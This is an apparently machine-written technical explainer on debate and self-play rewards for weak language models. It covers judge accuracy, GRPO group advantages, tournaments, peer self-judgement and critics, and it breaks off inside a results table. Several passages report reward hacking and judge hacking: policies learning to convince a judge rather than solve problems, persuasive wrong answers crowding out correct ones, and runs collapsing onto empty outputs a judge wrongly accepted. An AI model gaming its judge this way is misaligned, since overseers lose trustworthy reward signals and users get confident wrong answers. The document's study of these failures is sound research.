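# Self-play and debate rewards when the starting model is weak

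## Debate rewards, self-play and what it means to start weak

In debate training, copies of a language model compete to convince a judge. The copies give rival answers to a question, or one copy answers and another attacks the answer. The judge, a person or another model, picks a winner, and training then makes the winning text more likely and the losing text less likely. The judge works without an answer key, so the method could in principle extend to questions that have none. AI safety researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most experiments since have used models that could already do the task fairly well. The effect of the same reward on a model that solves few or no problems is much less clear.

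### The parts of a training run

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but the six multiples of 15 are counted twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A solver who forgets the overlap answers 53.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Given this problem a hundred times, a model might answer 53 sixty times, the correct 47 ten times, and other numbers the rest of the time. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. Its solve rate on a problem, p, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, here 0.1. Coverage is a cruder measure of whether at least one correct answer appears in as many samples as it is practical to draw. The answer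 53 is a false majority, a wrong answer that the policy gives more often than the correct one.

The two main ways to change a policy are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies worked solutions and the model is trained to be more likely to write them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally.

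The simplest score is a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer with 47 and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to game but coarse. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that it gives a correct proof with a single typo the same score as a complete hallucination. Similarly, a solver who counted both lists correctly but forgot the overlap gets the same 0 as one who wrote nonsense.

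A debate reward replaces the program with a judge and rewards the model for convincing that judge against an opponent. The opponent is usually the same model or an earlier version of it, which makes the training self-play. The judge can be a separate model that training never changes. It can also be the policy itself or a model of similar ability, an arrangement called peer judgement here. Comparison accuracy, q, measures a judge's usefulness as the probability that it prefers the correct answer when shown one correct and one incorrect answer. At q = 0.5, the judge does no better than chance.

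### The debate game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, nobody needs to run the debate, because the opening answer is the useful output.

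The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice answers 47, Bob answers 53, and Alice says that Bob has counted 15 twice. The judge only has to check that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5, which is easier than solving the problem, and Bob has no good reply. Irving and colleagues support this intuition with a theorem. If the judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, a judge who inspects answers can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters, so it guarantees nothing when the debaters are weak. If Alice reaches 47 by luck and cannot find the double counting, she cannot refute Bob's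 answer.

Training runs use the game in two main forms. One compares two or more rival answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives a recent example from moral argument, without any back-and-forth. The policy writes eight arguments about a dilemma and then judges them itself, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. A preference that flips when the order flips counts as a tie. Each argument's reward is a strength score calculated from these comparisons, minus a penalty for length.

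The other form has one answer and one critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained on mathematics, in which a single policy plays both parts. As Alice it solves the problem, and as Bob it writes a short critique of the solution. A separate, frozen judge model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice wins. If six votes go to Alice, her reward r is 0.75 and Bob's is 1 − r, or 0.25.

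The judge's task differs between the two forms. When debaters offer rival answers, the judge decides which is better, so one of them wins even if the answers are 53 and 60 and the correct answer is 47. When a critic challenges a single answer, the judge decides whether that answer is right, and Bob, the critic, gains from any rejection, even if the answer was correct. Some experiments assign the sides in advance. Irving and colleagues deliberately let debaters choose what to argue for, and this choice is essential for teaching because a debater ordered to defend 53 may learn to argue better without becoming more likely to answer 47.

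### The curriculum argument and its premise

Irving and colleagues briefly considered a weak start. They list a "natural curriculum structure" among their reasons for optimism. If both debaters, Alice and Bob, begin with random parameters, Alice only needs to be better than a random agent to beat Bob, and the same holds for Bob. As Alice improves, Bob faces a harder task and has to improve too. Neither ever meets a much stronger opponent, and nobody has to prepare easy problems for them. Srivastava and Aggarwal call this effect an "autocurriculum". The precedent was self-play in board games such as Go, where it had worked very well.

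In Go, the rules decide who wins. Even when two beginners play badly, the winner has really won, and imitating the winner is a small step towards good play. In a debate, the result depends on a judge. If one beginner answers 53 and the other 47, and neither can explain the overlap, the judge has to choose between two unhelpful arguments. The self-play curriculum can start working only if the debater with the right answer tends to win even when both debate poorly. This is a stronger assumption than the claim about lies and refutations, which can be true of skilled debaters and false of clumsy ones.

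The usual statements of the premise don't mention how skilled the players are. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of the field, describes it as the idea that picking the stronger argument in a debate is easier than producing the correct answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal find the related assumption, that verifying is easier than generating, most defensible in mathematics, formal reasoning and code, where a compiler or a symbolic rule can check the result. Debate is least needed in those subjects, since a verifiable reward is available.

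The experiment in the 2018 paper does not test the curriculum either, because its players did not learn. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate. The players chose each move by searching over 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge, which approximates expert play from the first game.

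Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would be honest and merely miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also described a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that returns to lying. They noted that the method needs debaters of roughly equal strength. Giving both players the same parameters meets this condition, but both can still be weak.

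Taken literally, a random start makes little sense for language. Random legal moves in Go still lead to a finished game with a score, whereas a language model with random parameters chooses almost evenly among tens of thousands of tokens and writes noise. In practice, debaters start from a pretrained model, which writes fluently but may still fail nearly every problem in a given domain. Fluency probably makes the premise harder to satisfy, because it can make wrong answers more appealing to a judge. The moral-argument tournament shows that a model can learn what its judge rewards without becoming more accurate. After training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' policy changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of pairs when the order of the options was reversed, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at picking the right moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This is one small model in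 a domain where correctness is hard to define, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic.

### Scoring answers against their group

How a reward changes the policy depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each problem it samples a group of answers, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

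A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Positive advantages push the probability of the text up and negative ones push it down.

Suppose the policy answers the counting problem eight times and a program finds that two of the answers are 47, the correct number. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the computation it used. A group of eight correct answers is equally uninformative, though less worrying. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) states that the method learns from a prompt only when the rewards in its group differ.

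If samples are independent and the solve rate is p, the chance that a group of K answers contains no correct one is (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16: the chance is about 0.3% at a solve rate of 0.3, 2.8% at 0.2, and 18.5% at 0.1. The same formula gives 85% at a solve rate of 0.01. So as problems get harder, the signal falls off over a fairly narrow range of p.

One popular remedy is to discard groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has filled its batch with problems that have both correct and incorrect answers. This avoids wasting computation on updates that would have no effect. However, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size almost guarantees that the system discards the hard problems, so training settles on those of middling difficulty.

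An answer checker gives eight wrong answers the same score, but a judge can still rank them, so the advantages are no longer zero. This might help a weak model. A judge that prefers a solution that counts both lists correctly but fails to account for the overlap is giving partial credit that a verifiable reward withholds. But the judge may instead prefer the most confident tone, and training will move the policy in that direction just as readily. A comparison can teach correctness itself only when the pair is informative, meaning exactly one answer is correct. What the policy learns from two wrong answers depends on which one the judge prefers and why, so under a debate reward, a change in the policy during training is not evidence of progress.

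### Four kinds of weakness

"Weak" covers several conditions that call for different treatment.

The policy may produce the correct answer only rarely, in which case more sampling helps. With a solve rate of 0.01, a group of 16 samples is usually all wrong, but a group of 256 would contain at least one correct answer about 92% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* replaces the fixed group size with adaptive sampling so that hard problems also yield a signal.

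A weak starting model may not produce a correct answer within any realistic number of samples, even though a language model gives every string some probability. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe an "exploration cliff" in program writing, where the probability of stumbling on a working program shrinks exponentially with its length. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a direct test. On a task that the starting model could not solve even occasionally, four training methods received no reward, and two of them still had none after about five times as much training. All four succeeded on a version that the starting model solved about 20% of the time. Some of the methods were built to extract finer-grained signals from each attempt, which suggests that such signals cannot replace an occasional success.

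Sometimes a model has the skill but scores poorly because of the format or the prompt. For example, if it writes "so the answer is 47" in a sentence and the scoring program reads only a designated answer box, the recorded score is 0. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared two scoring programs on 500 science questions. The program that read only the box found that reinforcement learning had raised a model's accuracy by 30.6 percentage points, while one that also read answers stated in the text found a rise of 9.8 points in the same outputs. Across four pairs of models before and after training, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from format, though a larger pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no such effect. A solve rate near zero may therefore result from the scoring program rather than a lack of skill. *What Broke & Why* (Verma,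 2026), a practitioner's handbook, advises readers whose reward is stuck at zero to check the answer extractor and the format reward as well as the variance within groups.

Finally, the judge may be weak while the policy is strong. The policy can solve the problem, but the danger is judge hacking, where it gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Most debate research concerns this case, because debate was originally meant to let people oversee systems that outperform them. Irving and colleagues had no such systems in 2018 and suggested imitating the gap by giving debaters information that the judge lacks. Later studies pair a large model with a smaller judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings, in which the debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems unaided and each outperformed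 its judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and began slightly below its judge, which solved about two thirds of the problems.

These studies can show whether debate keeps a capable model honest before a less capable judge, but not whether debate can make a weak model capable. The second question arises when correct answers are rare, absent or hidden. Peer judgement makes the problem harder, because a policy that seldom finds the correct answer must also recognise it when a copy of itself writes it.

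## How comparisons between answers raise or fail to raise accuracy

Two numbers decide whether comparisons can improve a weak policy: its solve rate p and the judge's comparison accuracy q. In the simplest scheme, the policy writes two independent answers to a problem, a judge picks one, and the winner replaces the pair. With probability p² both answers are correct, and the winner is correct whichever one the judge picks. With probability (1 − p)² both are wrong, and no verdict can help. The remaining probability, 2p(1 − p), belongs to informative pairs, and the judge picks the correct answer in a fraction q of them. The winner is therefore correct with probability

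p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

The factor 2q − 1 measures how far the judge is from chance. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. In the counting problem, where the policy gives the correct answer, 47, 10% of the time, a judge with q = 0.6 raises the solve rate to 11.8% in one round. Majority voting would settle on 53, the false majority, but comparisons can favour a rare correct answer if the judge prefers it to wrong answers more often than not.

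*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a knockout tournament between answers can raise accuracy without any training. The algorithm samples N answers to one problem, pairs them at random, and sends the winners to the next round until one answer is left. The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that p is above zero, and that q is above one half for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. Under these assumptions, accuracy rises in each round by at least the amount in the formula, and the final winner's chance of being correct approaches 1 as N grows.

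They also tested the algorithm on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, using a mixture of two models with about 70 billion parameters each. With 64 answers per question, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On the questions where their measurements suggested that the assumptions held, accuracy in fresh runs rose from 55% to 80%. These models were not weak, and a guess on a multiple-choice test is sometimes right.

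### Three regimes and a fixed point at zero

Applying the formula repeatedly moves the solve rate towards 1 if q is above 0.5 and towards 0 if q is below 0.5. If q is exactly 0.5, the solve rate stays the same. The speed of the change depends on how far q is from 0.5.

A policy with p = 0 stays at 0 even with a perfect judge, because it never produces an informative pair. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit in a mathematical model of GRPO with an unreliable answer checker, where training cannot improve a policy that gives no probability to any correct solution.

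Their model has the same three regimes, which they looked for in practice by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on unseen problems rose when the corrupted reward was still higher for correct programs on average, and fell when it was higher for incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a related recursion for GRPO with a reliable checker, in which the success probability settles at a fixed point above the reference model's, but not necessarily at 1.

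Some results fit the three regimes less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which completely random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 percentage points, although the formula predicts no change. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the same rewards, and researchers still disagree about whether the Qwen gain came from the training algorithm, from test questions in the model's earlier training data, or from skills the model already had. In another study cited in the review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a policy below its starting point, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Being better than chance may therefore not be enough for real judges, whose errors are rarely random.

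### From 2% to 50%

When a policy solves 2% of problems (p = 0.02), only 3.9% of answer pairs are informative, meaning that one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Both answers are wrong in 96% of pairs, and both are correct in one pair out of 2,500. If the comparison picks the correct answer in 60% of informative pairs (q = 0.6), the first round raises the solve rate from 2% to about 2.4%. Each of the early rounds multiplies the solve rate by a little under 1.2, and it passes 50% in round 21. With q = 0.8, the early multiplier is close to 1.6, and the solve rate passes 50% in round eight.

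Running these rounds as a literal tournament requires many answers, because each round discards half of them. Sixty-four answers last for six rounds, which raise the solve rate to only 5.8% at q = 0.6. Eight rounds need 256 answers to the same problem, and twenty-one rounds need 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

Asking the judge about each pair many times is much cheaper. If every pair gets K comparisons and the majority verdict counts, the theorem of Chen and colleagues limits the probability of failure to

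(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that no sample is correct, and the second limits the chance that a correct answer loses along the way. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.6, 70 answers and 167 comparisons per pair bring the total just below one half, using about 11,500 comparisons instead of two million. Leucci and Liu (2018) showed in *A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons* that the number of comparisons needed to find one of the best k items among n grows as (n/k) log n for almost all values of k, the same rate as when comparisons never err. Here k/n corresponds to the solve rate, so the number of comparisons rises roughly in proportion to 1/p.

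These savings require the judge's errors to be independent across repetitions. A language model judge that also misses the overlap in the counting problem will prefer 53 to 47 every time. If a judge has q = 0.6 because it always gets 60% of pairs right and always gets the other 40% wrong, repeating the question does not raise its accuracy.

### What changes when the policy learns

Training can require far fewer answers than the tournament because the policy changes between rounds. Each round draws new answers from an improved distribution instead of narrowing down one fixed set. If every update moved the policy as far as one round of replacement, 21 rounds with groups of 16 would use 336 answers per problem.

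What a policy learns on one problem can also help it solve others. At a solve rate of 2%, 72% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. But a policy that learns to subtract the overlap in one counting problem may then solve other counting problems, including some for which it had never sampled a correct answer. The figure of two million applies to a problem solved in isolation.

Real updates may also change p more slowly than the formula suggests. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, the average update increases the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Random errors by the judge multiply this update by 2q − 1, as in the formula, but the resulting change in p depends on the algorithm. Rad and colleagues find that in GRPO it is proportional to [p(1 − p)]² instead of p(1 − p). One factor reflects how rarely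 the policy samples a correct answer, and the other reflects how little a change in the model's internal scores affects a small probability. If the spread of rewards stays constant, the relative growth in p is nearly seven times slower at 2% than at 20%. In the replacement scheme, it would be slightly faster at 2%. An update that penalises distance from the previous policy makes the change proportional to p(1 − p) again.

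The formula also describes the policy's average path. With finite groups, the policy fluctuates randomly around that path, and Rad and colleagues compare this variation to genetic drift in a small population.

Transfer also has a drawback, because the policy can learn general ways of convincing the judge. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between training and validation reward widened much more under a verifiable reward than under a model judge. They concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems, possibly because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question while mathematical skills are more specific. A weak policy trained on many problems may therefore learn to convince the judge before it learns the mathematics.

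### When both answers are wrong

The formula leaves out pairs of wrong answers because they don't change p in that round. When the policy is weak, these pairs make up nearly all the data, and a judge still picks winners among them, unlike a verifiable reward.

Among 1,000 pairs of answers from a policy with p = 0.02, about 39 are informative, meaning that one answer is right and the other wrong. A judge with q = 0.6 gets about 24 of these right and 16 wrong, a net gain of 8 verdicts for correctness. If the judge also prefers the longer answer in 60% of the 960 pairs in which both answers are wrong, it gives 576 verdicts to the longer answer and 384 to the shorter one, a net gain of 192 for length. The net gain for length is then 24 times the net gain for correctness, although the judge favors the longer answer and the correct answer at the same 60% rate.

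Judges pick winners even on little evidence. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges in two ways. When they scored answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither scored one set of answers significantly higher. When asked to choose between the same answers, both still named winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score, the verdict often flipped when the comparison was repeated.

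Unstable verdicts of this kind do less damage than a steady preference. If the judge picks at random between two wrong answers, its verdicts cancel out on average and only add noise. To test this, Yu flipped about 25% of the comparison labels in a simulated lunar landing task. The final score dropped from 262 to 70 when the flips fell on random pairs, but only to 258 when they fell on nearly tied pairs.

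However, near-ties become a problem when they make up almost all of a learner's comparisons. In a second experiment, Yu used a language model as the judge and required the craft to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But in the first runs the craft crashed in every episode, and early in training almost every comparison was between two crashes, which the test had not prepared for. With more detailed descriptions of each flight, the judge reached 78% accuracy on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53% on nearly tied ones. The policies then learned to favour the left side, but only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. This was a pilot with five training runs on a control task, where some crashes are better than others, and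 the same may not be true of two wrong answers to a mathematics problem.

The more serious danger is a wrong answer that the judge prefers to the correct one. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but persuasive, and 88% are plainly wrong. The judge prefers both correct and persuasive answers to plainly wrong ones 80% of the time, but prefers a persuasive answer to a correct one 60% of the time. At the start, q, the average probability that the judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, is 0.76, which looks safe. If training repeatedly replaces each pair of answers with its winner, the solve rate climbs to 10% in six rounds because correct answers displace plainly wrong ones. But persuasive answers spread faster. They soon make up most of the wrong answers, so q falls below one half, and by round 16 the solve rate is back under 2%.

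Chen and colleagues assume that q is above one half for every pair, which is false in this example. Repeating the comparisons would make the result worse, turning a 60% preference for the persuasive answer into near certainty. Their second algorithm ranks answers by average win rate and tolerates some misjudged pairs, but it would also fail here because, at the start, a persuasive answer wins 76.6% of its comparisons and a correct one wins 75.4%.

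Kenton and colleagues found similar evidence when they showed the judge two solutions at once, hoping that a correct one would make an incorrect one less convincing. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. This was a preliminary run with a policy that already solved well over half of its problems, so informative pairs were common. A weaker policy would give the judge fewer chances to reward correctness, though it might also be worse at exploiting the judge. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy cannot exploit a judge's error if it is too weak to produce the text that triggers the error. But some triggers require no skill. In one study they review, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed after the policy found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, and most of those outputs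 were empty.

### One answer under attack

When a critic attacks a single answer, the useful signal is the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones:

J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | incorrect).

A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has J = 0.2. If this judge chose between two answers by voting on each separately and tossing a coin when the votes agreed, its comparison accuracy would be 0.5 + J/2, or 0.6. J therefore corresponds to 2q − 1, and its sign determines which of the same three regimes applies. A critic helps if it raises J. In three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, while acceptance of correct answers stayed about the same.

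J is more informative than overall accuracy when correct answers are rare. If a policy is correct only 2% of the time (p = 0.02), a judge that rejects every answer is 98% accurate, but its J is 0 and its verdicts provide no training signal.

Two judges with the same J can also have different effects on a weak policy. Suppose a policy with p = 0.02 produces 1,000 answers. The judge above accepts 16 correct answers and 588 wrong ones, so 2.6% of the accepted answers are correct. A stricter judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones also has J = 0.2, but it accepts 6 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so 5.8% are correct. Rad and colleagues' programming experiments suggest that the difference matters somewhat even for less extreme policies. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong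 ones. With clean rewards, it was 20.8.

A checker that accepts some wrong answers does not always lower accuracy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests passed some faulty programs but still separated right from wrong on average. The theory predicts that wrong programs should not become more common in that case, and a preregistered comparison found no meaningful loss of accuracy on held-out tasks. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and close to half of that excess went to programs with real bugs. However, these tests applied fixed criteria, unlike a judge that can be persuaded to accept a wrong answer.

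Under GRPO, a single mistaken vote by a judge can have a large effect on a group with no correct answers. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers and the judge votes eight times on each. If all but one of the votes are rejections, one answer receives a reward of 0.125 and the rest receive 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale, so the answer with the mistaken vote gets an advantage of +2.65. That is more than the +1.73 that each correct answer received when a program found two correct answers in a group of eight.

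### When the judge is as weak as the policy

So far q has been a constant, which suits a separate judge that is never trained. Under peer judgement, q may depend on p. The following model is only an illustration of how much this could matter. Suppose that

q = 0.5 + 0.4p,

so that a policy that solves nothing judges at chance, and one that solves everything judges with 90% accuracy. Then 2q − 1 is 0.8p, and the gain per round becomes 0.8p²(1 − p). Treating the rounds as continuous time, the number needed to go from a starting rate p₀ to 50% is

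[1/p₀ − 2 + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / 0.8.

The table compares this with a judge whose q stays at 0.6. The continuous approximation slightly underestimates the number of rounds, giving 19.5 when starting from 2%, while the round-by-round calculation gives 21.

| Starting solve rate | q at the start | Rounds to 50% if q rises with p | Rounds to 50% if q stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 128.2 | 23.0 |
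| 0.02 | 0.508 | 64.9 | 19.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.520 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.540 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.580 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

With a constant judge, starting at 1% instead of 20% roughly triples the time. With a judge that shares the policy's weakness, starting at 1% takes about 128 rounds, compared with fewer than 6 when starting at 20%. Nearly half of those 128 rounds are spent getting from 1% to 2%. During that time q is barely above one half, so even a small bias towards length or confidence would outweigh the signal. Gradient training could lengthen the early phase further. If the change in p includes the extra factor that Rad and colleagues found in GRPO, halving a small solve rate makes progress about eight times slower instead of four times.

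This model uses a straight line for convenience, and its assumption that q starts at one half may be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparisons help with reasoning because the judge can inspect two derivations side by side, but that q may be close to or below 0.5 when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the line starts lower, at q = 0.45 + 0.4p, it crosses one half at p = 0.125, which becomes a tipping point. Under the same training procedure, a policy that starts at 15% improves, while one that starts at 10% gets worse with every round.

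The assumption that q rises with p is also uncertain. Some evidence from comparing easy and hard problems supports it. In a study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier working without reference answers wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. But as the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. A better policy makes more convincing mistakes, so its judge has to improve to keep q from falling. That study did not train the policy against the verifier, and a judge that improves along with the policy might prevent the decline. If it doesn't, q could rise at first and then fall, and the solve rate would stop rising well below 1.

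## Whether a weak solver can judge its peers

A judge can recognise a correct answer by applying a rule that settles the question, by recalling the answer, or by solving the problem and comparing results. Applying a rule may take little skill at solving problems, but recalling or deriving the answer takes the ability that a weak policy lacks. The kind of problem therefore largely determines whether a weak policy's comparison accuracy, q, can rise above one half.

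### Where checking is easier than solving

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. With the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and the target 49, finding 4 × 6 + 25 takes some trial and error, while checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. The gap between finding and checking is even wider for formal proofs and programs with tests.

The counting problem has no such shortcut. A judge who sees only the answers 47 and 53 has to count again and runs the same risk of forgetting the overlap. A written solution makes the task easier, but the judge still has to notice that a step is missing.

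Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models gain from checking their own work. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer. The researchers kept the answers that passed and defined the generation–verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all answers.

One check was a knockout tournament. On a single problem, the gap after its first round is the gain per round in the recursion for p and q.

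On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models solved some problems but gained nothing from nearly every kind of check. These models included Llama-2 7B and the half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2. But when the smallest Qwen-2 model rated each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", keeping the top-rated answers raised accuracy by 3.4 points. When it reasoned before giving a verdict or a score, the gain was less than 0.7 points. For larger models, reasoning was the more reliable method. When models reasoned before giving a score, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute.

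On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for checking an answer that depends on it.

The results for Sudoku are more surprising because they show that even a simple check can be beyond a particular model. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2.1% of its attempts and gained nothing from checking them. It probably had correct solutions to choose from, since 128 attempts would include at least one 93% of the time if the solve rate were the same for every puzzle. The 72-billion-parameter model started at 8.8% and gained 17 points. The researchers suggest that models see many checks of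 mathematical work during pretraining but few of Sudoku grids.

### A small model as its own judge

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested self-judgement in training, using 4,000 Countdown puzzles and two base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned), Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The model wrote an expression, then judged it true or false in response to a second prompt, and that verdict became the reward.

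Both models reached higher accuracy on unseen puzzles than with a reward for confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5. The share of expressions that were actually correct kept rising. This rise is better evidence that the reward carried useful information than the accuracy of the verdicts is, because overall accuracy can be misleading when most answers are wrong.

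The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The unsuccessful prompt listed four conditions, such as using every number exactly once, and asked for a verdict. The successful one also told the model not to look for an expression of its own, to reject empty or invalid answers immediately, and to calculate the expression's value before comparing it with the target. The prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which instruction mattered.

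An instruction-tuned version of the same model succeeded with both prompts. It started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model's final result, and finished above 80%. He and colleagues conclude that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions. This is encouraging for weak policies, because a model may be able to follow a checking procedure before it can reliably solve the problem. However, this requires a checking procedure to exist, and in Countdown a few lines of code can carry it out without a model.

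### Problems the judge cannot solve

Without a checking procedure, a judge often tries to solve the problem itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. For a judge that votes on each answer separately, this corresponds to q.

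Better solvers were generally better judges, but this depended on the problem's difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts on average, accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics and fell below 0.5 in language reasoning. A q of 0.65 would be enough for slow progress from a low solve rate, but the weakest judges did not reach it in mathematics.

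As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were judging. In the hard group, the judge's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections. Mistaken rejections are especially harmful for a weak policy because its correct answers are already rare.

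Errors in judgment may also accumulate. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves, the gap between how well they judged answers and how well they produced them shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds. One model became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. The researchers suggest that it was failing to recognise rare correct answers.

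Judges catch more of the mistakes made by weak solvers than of those made by stronger ones. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while stronger models built a coherent argument on an early mistake. But when solvers judge their peers, weaker solvers are also weaker judges. The results from *Mind the Gap* suggest that this loss in judging ability usually outweighs the advantage of easier mistakes, since the smallest models gained least from checking their own answers.

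A judge can become much more accurate when given the knowledge it lacks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the last figure comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference. The judge evidently reasoned well enough to decide many cases correctly once it had the facts, but a weak policy judging its peers is given neither the facts nor a reference answer.

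### What a critic adds

A critic might point out what the judge has missed. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree and explained why. After rebuttals from both sides, a weaker model judged the solution. In the baseline, called consultancy, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

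The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. Debate helped in three of the five pairings.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
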